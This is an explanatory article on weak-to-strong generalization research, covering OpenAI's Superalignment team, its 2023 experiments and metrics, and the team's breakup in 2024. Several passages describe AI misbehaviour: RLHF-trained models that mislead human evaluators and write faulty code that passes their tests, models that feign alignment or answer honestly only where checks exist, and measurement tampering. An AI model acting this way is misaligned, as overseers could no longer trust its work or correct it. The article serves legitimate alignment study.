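# Weak-to-strong generalization research after the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

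## The problem of supervising stronger models, and the team formed to solve it in 2023

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from the flawed labels of a weaker supervisor and ends up better at the task than the supervisor. It matters to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because people increasingly have to train systems whose output they cannot fully check, which makes humans the weaker supervisor. In July 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, formed a team called Superalignment to work on this problem. The team published its first weak-to-strong experiments that December. It lost both its leaders and broke up in May 2024, and researchers at universities and other companies have continued the work since.

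### Training from human judgments

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not readily follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data that brings out the behavior they want. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. Assistants like ChatGPT also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It gives each response a score *r* and estimates the probability that people prefer response B to response A as σ(*r*_B − *r*_A), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Further training then makes the assistant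 more likely to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

This procedure relies entirely on the people comparing answers to judge which are correct. If they prefer a wrong answer, the reward model learns to score such answers highly and the assistant learns to produce more of them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the Superalignment team's founding paper on the subject, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model's answers about it are honest, or whether the code is safe to run. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that RLHF will not scale, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

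In 2023 the case that this was a problem rested mostly on argument. Direct evidence came in 2024, when Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models with ordinary RLHF and paid people to judge the output before and after. One model answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. On programming, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while actual correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions, with a reward model trained for that task, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing.

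For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because their evaluators checked programs in much the same way. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators devised, and its programs were harder to read. Nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. The three-minute limit is artificial, and the same people would have caught far more with a free afternoon. But the limit stands in for the difficulty of checking a stronger system's work, where extra time might not help.

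### A small model in place of the human

This problem is hard to study directly because it arises mostly on tasks that people cannot check, where nobody can score the result of an experiment. Burns and colleagues got around this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model, the student, in place of the future system. They chose tasks with known correct answers, which they withheld from the student and could use to score it.

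Leike's post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* credits the idea to Collin Burns, who led the team's work on generalization. In July 2023, Leike described a slightly different early version, in which the group split datasets into easy problems, which a small model gets right, and harder ones, then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. By December, the main experiment used the small model's labels for every problem, including the incorrect labels.

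It takes three training runs. Suppose the task is to say whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The experimenters split the training questions in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, with correct labels. The small model then labels the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct. The split matters because a model can memorize the questions it trained on, and its labels for those would look better than its real ability.
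2. **The strong student.** They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half, using only the small model's labels.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score stands for the best that the large model could do on the task.

All three models then take the same test, and the experimenters mark it against the correct answers.

The second run might only produce a copy of the supervisor, because the training objective rewards agreement with the weak labels, including their errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data a naive fit should give perfect imitation. They hope for a better result because pretraining has already given the large model some internal representation of what makes a scientific answer right. Judging whether an answer is correct may therefore be easier for it to learn than predicting what the small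 model would say, errors included. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for, without teaching it any science. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to use knowledge or ability that it already has.

The design is inexpensive, needs no human subjects, and works with any pair of models and any task with known answers, which must explain some of its later popularity. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) repeats the same three runs, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, still uses a weak model in place of humans. This substitution is also the design's weakest point, since a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

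### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine the three test scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the gap is 30 points, the student has closed 20 of them, and PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A PGR of 1 means the student learned as well from flawed labels as it would have from correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, points out that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly gets exactly 0. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student that scores 54% has a PGR of −0.2.

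PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor and the ceiling score close together. An error of *e* points in the student's score shifts PGR by *e* divided by the gap. At around 90% accuracy, a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about one point. A one-point error moves PGR by only 0.03 when the gap is 30 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points, so a student that recovered half the gap could easily appear to have recovered all of it or none. Errors in the supervisor and ceiling scores add to the problem because they change the gap itself.

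Performance gap recovered (PGR) is hard to interpret without the three scores behind it: the weak model's, the weak-to-strong model's and the strong ceiling. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three models were nearly perfect on them, which left no gap to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports strong ceilings of only 7.4% and 12.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the gaps had to be smaller than that. It also treats PGR as invalid wherever the weak model beats the ceiling, since the denominator is then negative. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in PGR across different weak models and used test accuracy instead. Anthropic picked its pair of models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

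PGR also doesn't show whether using a weak supervisor was worthwhile. Training the supervisor requires correct labels, which could have been used to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training would have been better, even if PGR is high.

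Both measures require known correct answers. These would not exist in the situation the experiment imitates, so nobody could train the ceiling model or compute the PGR. A high score in the experiment is evidence that a method works on cases people can check, but applying it to other cases requires a further inference.

### How it differs from scalable oversight

The older response to the same problem is scalable oversight, which Leike defines as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks. In the simplest version, one model writes code and a second model, the critic, points out a possible bug, so that a person can confirm a bug they would have missed alone. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. Most of these techniques rely on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it.

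Ansh, writing on LessWrong with help from several other alignment researchers, gives the clearest account of how scalable oversight differs from weak-to-strong generalization. Scalable oversight aims to make the overseer stronger than the system, which restores the normal conditions of machine learning, while weak-to-strong generalization aims to make the student generalize correctly from a weak overseer's bad labels. In the code example, scalable oversight would correct the label. With weak-to-strong generalization, the person would still sometimes approve buggy code, and researchers hope the student would learn to write code that works anyway.

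A developer can use both. People could compare responses with a critic's help, and the developer could then train a large reward model on those improved but still imperfect comparisons, using the best weak-to-strong method available. Ansh argues that researchers should treat the two as a single research direction, and that they mostly had not because the weak models were not capable enough. A weak model has to follow instructions before it can take part in a debate or use a critique, and the GPT-2-level supervisors in OpenAI's experiments were far below that level.

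Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization fail in different ways. With scalable oversight, a person at least looks at the work. Leike wrote that developers who apply weak-to-strong generalization to tasks without an answer key take a "leap of faith on generalization", and that a superhuman model could be expected to recognize when they do. He added that he was not a fan of this leap, and suggested using the method as a check on models trained in other ways. Ansh, who like Leike favored the research, saw no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a model that was deliberately working against its overseers.

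### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment. They had four years to meet their goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. The team had about 20 people that month. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred.

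The team could stay small because it planned to have AI do most of the work. It aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to align superintelligence. Leike divided the tasks to automate into two groups. One was ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected the rest of the field to automate anyway. The other was deciding which experiments would advance alignment, which the team would have to automate itself. He eventually wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because even a small remainder left to people would limit the speed of the whole effort.

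The automated researcher had to be trustworthy, and OpenAI planned three lines of work to make it so. The first was to develop a training signal for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, using scalable oversight and research on generalization. The second was to validate the model by automating searches for bad behavior and for signs of problems in its internals. The third was to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the team's methods detected them.

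Leike took up generalization late. He told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid relying on it by making sure that the tasks people checked were of the same kind as the tasks they didn't check, because neural networks generalize poorly and unpredictably to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The new group under Burns asked whether researchers could understand such generalization well enough to use it. Burns and colleagues later said their work addressed one step of the plan, aligning the first model able to automate alignment research. They expected that model to already exceed people in important respects, so RLHF alone would probably not be enough to align it.

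Filan pressed Leike on this point. He argued that an automated alignment researcher would have to be smart, creative and very good at reasoning about misalignment, and asked what would be left for the team to solve if it could safely align one. Leike answered that the first such system would not tackle superintelligence directly. It would work on aligning a somewhat more capable successor, which would do the same in turn. In his later post, he wrote that the team's techniques were aimed at models with up to about 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model, and that superintelligence might lie beyond 10 billion times. He called the first figure an educated guess. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment of resources but wrote that he could not see how the strategy made the hard parts of the problem easier rather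 than harder. Leike's reply to Filan shows that work would remain, but it also means that humans, as the weak supervisors, have to get the first handover right before any automated help arrives.

Leike set intermediate goals for the four years. By mid-2025, he wanted to know which techniques could align the automated researcher, so that the remaining work was mostly engineering. He wanted the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, if models were good enough by then. The team had tried using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research and found it not very useful. When Filan asked what would happen if the models arrived on schedule but the alignment work did not, Leike said "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal."

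## The first experiments and their reception, December 2023

Burns and colleagues released their experiments on December 14, 2023, with open-source code and a grant program for outside researchers. Large models trained on a small model's labels nearly always beat the small model. The margin varied widely between tasks, and the large models did worst on the task closest to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

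### Models and tasks

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in these experiments is a small member of this family that is roughly as capable as the GPT-2 OpenAI released in 2019, rather than GPT-2 itself.

The first group of tasks was 22 public language datasets covering commonsense reasoning, ethics, sentiment and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of yes and no answers so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice science question, for example, became several questions, each asking whether one proposed answer was correct.

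In the second task, chess, the model was given the moves so far and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labeled another 50,000 for the student. Each weak label was a single move, with no probability attached.

For the third task, the models predicted which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred, using OpenAI's comparison data. Reward models make the same kind of prediction in RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the reward model predicted preferences but did not train an assistant with it.

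The table gives the results of plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, with PGR as a percentage of the gap.

| Task | PGR | Trend as the student grows and the supervisor stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
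| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

The trends matter more than the levels because, in the real problem, the gap between supervisor and student keeps growing. On the language tasks, students further ahead of their supervisors recovered a larger share of the performance gap, an encouraging result. In chess, they recovered a smaller share. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the language tasks went so much better than reward modeling, and listed the question for future work. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

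In the chess experiments, PGR also failed to show when weak labels had made a model worse. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the large models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with very weak supervisors performed worse after fine-tuning than before, but their PGR was still zero or more because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before fine-tuning.

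### How much the students copied

The students picked up some of their supervisors' errors. In reward modeling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The student was getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels on new examples, including the mistakes, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly.

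Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modeling and 15 points on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, so Burns and colleagues call this cheating. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later similarly warned, based on theory, that too much training makes the student overfit to the weak labels.

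Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Theorists have since worked out several explanations of when a student should beat its teacher.

There was also some evidence that weak labels bring out knowledge the student model already has. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal activations. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model had been trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to recover from the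 activations.

### The confidence loss

The most successful remedy changes the target that the student trains toward. In plain fine-tuning, the target for each question is the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a second term that pulls the student toward its own current answer:

$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that the answer to question *x* is yes, and *f*_w(*x*) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The term *f̂*_t(*x*) is the student's own prediction rounded to a flat yes (1) or no (0), and α sets how much it counts. For each batch of questions, training goes as follows:

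1. The student gives its probability for every question in the batch.
2. The training program rounds the higher half of these probabilities to 1 and the lower half to 0. It can do this because the datasets contain equal numbers of yes and no answers.
3. It mixes each rounded answer with the weak label, in the proportions α and 1 − α, to get the target.
4. It adjusts the student toward that target.

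Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives a correct answer a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.9. In plain fine-tuning the target is 0.3, so training pulls the student strongly toward the supervisor's error. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The gap between the student's prediction and the target shrinks from 0.6 to 0.075, and the push on the student's output before it becomes a probability shrinks in proportion, to an eighth of its former size.

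The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At the start, only the weak labels count, and the student can learn from them which task to do. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. From then on, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, and a weak label that disagrees can only make the target less extreme. The method relies on the student's early answers being mostly right, because the added term also reinforces confident mistakes.

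The method mostly worked on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a talk the week of the release, Burns described a supervisor with about 60% accuracy and a student with more than 80%, and said that the method helped on roughly three quarters of the language datasets. Students trained this way also agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer errors, as intended. Burns and colleagues had checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which could have inflated the results, but they did not use GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets in those checks.

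The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also did little good, or some harm, when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The rounding step is practical only when there are few possible answers and the developer knows roughly how common each one is, so it is hard to apply to chess moves or written text.

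### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

For chess, Burns and colleagues tried using intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labeled a fresh set for a third, which then labeled puzzles for the largest. This followed, on a small scale, the team's longer plan for each generation of AI to help align a somewhat more capable successor.

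Bootstrapping worked on chess because plain fine-tuning did well there when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large. Accuracy leveled off as the student grew when training used one large step, but kept rising with several small steps. By the same reasoning, bootstrapping should help little where PGR does not fall as the gap grows, and in preliminary experiments it produced small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling. The reward modeling result is a problem for the longer-term plan, because a developer would want to pass a reward model from one generation to the next.

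Reward modeling required a different method. Burns and colleagues removed the human preference labels from the ChatGPT comparison data and fine-tuned the large model to predict the text of all the responses, including the bad ones. They then trained it on the weak supervisor's preferences. They hoped the extra training on relevant text would make response quality more prominent in the model's internal representations. Earlier research had similarly found that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews also learns to represent whether a review is favorable.

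This step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had gone through the same step. Combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, it brought PGR to roughly 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks, but finding that moment again requires correct answers. Some of the responses also came from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned from them what good responses look like, which a weak supervisor could not have taught it.

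Most of the other methods Burns and colleagues tried failed. Standard ways of limiting how much a model changes during fine-tuning made no significant difference, and neither did averaging the model's weights during training. Using only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70–80%. They did not tune these methods carefully, so some might still work. They presented even the successful methods as proofs of concept, and none worked consistently across all three kinds of task. Later experiments on open models have tested several of these methods again.

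### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two respects in which their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model.

The first difference is in how easily the model can imitate its supervisor's mistakes. GPT-4 was trained on human text, which did not particularly prepare it to predict the mistakes of a small language model. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, so it might learn to give the answer a human evaluator would give, even when it could give a more accurate one.

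To see how much this could matter, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could match the labels by copying them. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since no human supervisor would print the label in the question, but it shows that the main result depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

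A second test compared different kinds of errors at the same error rate. Burns and colleagues first trained supervisors on a subset of the internal features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their judgments exactly, and it hardly improved on them. They then took correct labels and flipped enough at random to match that error rate. The student did much better than these labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out over many examples. Human errors are not random, since people tend to miss the same subtle bug or fall for the same confident tone, and a model can learn those patterns.

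The second difference is what the student already knows. Simple science questions like those in the experiments almost certainly appear in GPT-4's pretraining data, along with people's correct answers. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage." Superhuman knowledge would not appear in pretraining data in the same way, and might be harder to bring out.

Their own prompting results suggest that the concern is serious. On seven language tasks, the largest models, shown five correctly labeled examples and given no fine-tuning, came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many of the tasks. With five weakly labeled examples, the largest students did about as well as plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did best. An audience member at Burns's talk asked whether the model would have done better if the experimenters had ignored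 the weak supervision. Burns replied that prompting was competitive only for the very largest models, and that there were strong reasons to expect it to break down in the future. His first point is not very reassuring, since the largest models are the ones that matter here.

An experiment with images gives a better answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for two newer models that had learned from images alone, without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the larger model's features reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, for a PGR of about 42%. The smaller model's PGR was about 58%. So weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a student that has already seen people do the task. But people can recognize what is in a photograph, and knowledge that no human has could still be harder to elicit.

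### Proposals to combine it with scalable oversight

Researchers responded within days, and much of the early discussion was about how the new approach fits with scalable oversight. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike listed eight possible combinations, some of which use one method as a first step toward the other. For example, people could judge a set of debates between AI systems, and a strong model could learn to extend their judgments to new debates. Or people could break a task into pieces small enough to judge, and a reward model trained on their preferences could supervise the pieces. Leike also suggested using scalable oversight wherever people can check the work and generalization where they can't.

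Leike seemed most comfortable using one method to check the other. A developer could train a model with scalable oversight, then score it with a reward model that had generalized from unaided human labels. Disagreement between the two would be a warning. He saw this as one of many consistency checks, along with asking the same question in different ways and inspecting the model's internals. A model that passed all of them would be either honest or "an incredibly consistent liar," and a lying model would need more ability to pass each added check. This works best when the checks fail for different reasons, because two models that learned from the same people could share those people's mistakes and so agree.

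He also made a rough estimate of how the combination could cover the factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, that the team was aiming for. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude. Another one or two might come from judging work being easier than doing it, which would leave one or two for scalable oversight and other techniques. These figures were guesses, except that the one for judging had some basis in OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The people OpenAI hired could judge responses from models trained with roughly 100 to 1,000 times more compute than models that wrote about as well as those people did.

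Ansh, whose post was online by December 18, proposed two more specific designs. In the first, a person reads the model's own critiques of two responses, chooses the better response, and records how confident they are in the choice. The developer then trains a reward model on the confident choices only, or on all of them with a term that encourages confident predictions. In the second, a person splits a task into parts and gives them to a small model. A larger model learns to imitate the whole arrangement, with noise added to the labels so that it can't simply simulate them.

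The December experiments give only limited support to either design. Filtering by confidence helped only when the labels were very bad, although in those experiments the confidence came from a small model that had not been shown any critiques. Random noise made the weak labels harder to simulate but did not make the students more accurate. Burns and colleagues also found the confidence loss ineffective on preference data, which the first design would use.

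Ansh also suggested putting off generalization from easy problems to hard ones for as long as possible. Ansh preferred to train AI on subjects that are as hard as alignment research but easier to check, such as designing secure cryptography, and hope that the skill would carry over. Ansh contrasted this with an approach people might imagine, in which AI is trained to do alignment research under weak human supervision in the hope that it generalizes well. Burns and colleagues had some evidence that going from easy to hard is difficult. When they trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models did no better on hard puzzles than without that training, and sometimes slightly worse. Nobody had yet tested whether skill carries over from cryptography to alignment research.

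### Models that do not want to help

The students in these experiments had no incentive to underperform. They were pretrained models answering quiz questions and solving chess puzzles, and their only obstacle was poor training labels. Several early critics objected that the experiments provide little evidence about the case people worry about most, in which a capable model has its own goals and behaves well only while it expects to be checked.

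Thilo Hagendorff, an alignment researcher at the University of Stuttgart, raised the problem in AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to*. He asked how the approach could work if future models have abilities that researchers don't know about, and noted that it did not address a superintelligence that pretends to be aligned. He also thought GPT-2 might be too poor a teacher to be informative, but he praised OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiments.

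A commenter on Ansh's post went further and expected that no weak-to-strong technique could pass a properly adversarial test. In such a test, one team prepares copies of the model that try to undermine a training method, and a second team has to show that the method works on them anyway. A model that can tell which answers people are able to check can get all of those right without being honest on the rest, so its record on checkable questions would look the same as an honest model's. The commenter expected some scalable oversight techniques to pass, and so considered them more reliable against models that deliberately subvert their overseers.

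Burns and colleagues had partly conceded the point in an appendix. Their plan assumes that a pretrained model, however capable, will not have long-term goals and so will not be deceptive at the outset. Developers would apply weak-to-strong methods at that stage and use the knowledge elicited from the model to build a safe agent. This answers the objection only if the assumption holds, and the experiments did not test it. Burns and colleagues wrote that their assumptions might not be valid and needed checking.

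At the talk, an audience member asked how anyone would know, without an answer key, that a model had learned what its supervisors intended. Burns suggested measuring how tightly the labels constrain the student. If many ways of generalizing fit the labels but give very different answers to new questions, developers should not trust the result. This measurement could expose an ambiguous training signal, but it would be less useful against a model that deliberately gives the expected answers. Burns said that most of this work was still to come.

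Another criticism applies even if the model isn't hostile. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, posted on December 23, argues that "what humans think" may well be more prominent inside a model than what is true, especially after training on human text. If so, a method that rewards confidence would make the model more confident about what humans think rather than what is true. The post also cites the lack of a reliably successful method in the December paper as some evidence that no fully general method exists, though that seems a lot to infer from a first round of lightly tuned experiments.

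It proposes working on a narrower problem, in which people have measurements that would be enough to judge an AI system's work, such as camera feeds or software tests, but the system could tamper with them. Failed attempts at tampering might leave evidence, and the model might produce a faked result through a different internal process than a real one. Researchers could look for these signs in the model's internals. This gives them more information than bad labels alone, but it covers only cases where good measurements exist.

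Ansh responded to the objection by separating two questions. The first is how well a method works on a model that isn't scheming, which experiments with known answers can measure. The second is how well it works on one that is scheming, which calls for the adversarial test. Ansh thought that test was probably too harsh on methods that examine a model's internals, because the opposing team could arrange those internals in ways that a real scheming model could not. Ansh did not think doubts about the second question invalidated the research.

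Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels closes when the strong model learns from the weak supervisor's labels instead. A high PGR is not evidence that the model has good intentions. Even a model with no aims of its own has to learn the right thing from flawed supervision, and that problem was far from solved in December 2023. On the ChatGPT comparisons, student models with no reason to hold back usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

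## The departures and the end of the team, November 2023 to August 2024

When Burns and colleagues released their paper on December 14, 2023, the Superalignment team had in practice lost Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders. Four weeks earlier, he had joined a board vote to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Over the next nine months, OpenAI dismissed two of the paper's authors, Jan Leike resigned, the company closed the team, and OpenAI's new head of alignment left for Anthropic.

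### The board crisis

The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) noted the next day that Sutskever had told an interviewer a month earlier that he was now focused on keeping an artificial superintelligence from going rogue. People therefore wondered whether Sutskever had acted because something in the laboratory had frightened him. Elon Musk, who had helped recruit him to OpenAI, publicly asked what had scared him so much, Fortune (2023) reported after Altman's return.

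Testimony in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI gives a more ordinary reason for Altman's firing. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified that it was due to a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause, and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had been considering action against Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In these accounts, the dispute was about whether the board could trust Altman, and the Superalignment team's research played no part.

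In an October 2025 deposition, described in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, but hundreds threatened to quit. He then signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He also lost his seat on the board.

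Accounts of the consequences for Sutskever's team come mostly from unnamed people. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) relied on about half a dozen sources familiar with the team. They said that after Thanksgiving 2023 Sutskever could not access the team's work and did not help direct it, contrary to reports that he was still leading the team remotely. They also said he had been the only member with enough standing inside the company to win arguments over computing power. Leike ran the team alone for its last six months.

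### Departures from February to May 2024

William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, resigned on February 15, 2024, and gave no reason at the time. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on safety elsewhere at OpenAI, also quit. He told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work.

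In April, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two of the December paper's authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed this in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI had also objected to a memo he sent the board about weak security. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* in July that raising security concerns had not led to his departure. The public record does not settle the motive for his dismissal.

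Sutskever announced his departure on May 14 in a post saying he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial." Hetzner (2024) reported that he endorsed Altman, two other executives, and Jakub Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. Commenting on the departure, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources spent on safety, while people interested in profits, like Altman, did not (Fortune, 2024).

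In the statements described here, Sutskever never says he resigned over the team's budget. Asked under oath why he left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. His farewell praise is hard to take at face value, since six months earlier he had accused Altman of habitual lying, but his testimony doesn't support the budget explanation either.

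Leike resigned partly over his team's computing budget. He posted only "I resigned" on May 15 and explained why two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time," until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

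In a joint reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They said this required a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities." Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. On that reading, weak-to-strong generalization was in a poor position, because its purpose was to prepare for models that did not yet exist.

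### The end of the team and the handover to Schulman

News of the team's dissolution came on May 17, the day Leike gave his reasons for resigning. OpenAI said it had begun "weeks ago" to integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn gives a different sequence, in which Leike resigned and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

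Both could be true if OpenAI had started to merge the work before it told everyone that the team would close. Who was responsible depends on the order of events. If the merger was underway in April, the leaders' exits did not cause it, and it may have been one of the things Leike was objecting to. If the company decided only after he left, it chose not to replace him. In either case, the team did not end for lack of members, since it started with about 20 people and still had about 25 after both leaders and several researchers had left.

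OpenAI named John Schulman, a cofounder, as scientific lead for its alignment work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Other safety teams remained, including Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks from AI systems. By the end of May the company had set up a safety committee of board members that included Altman, and Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* noted concerns that it would be policing itself. Neither Preparedness nor the committee had Superalignment's task of finding ways to train models that people cannot supervise.

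A reasonable argument for spreading the researchers out was that a separate team can develop methods that the people training the main models never adopt, while researchers who work alongside those people may find it easier to get their methods used. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The change makes a long-term project harder because its researchers now report to managers with nearer deadlines, and nobody at the company has the project as their main job.

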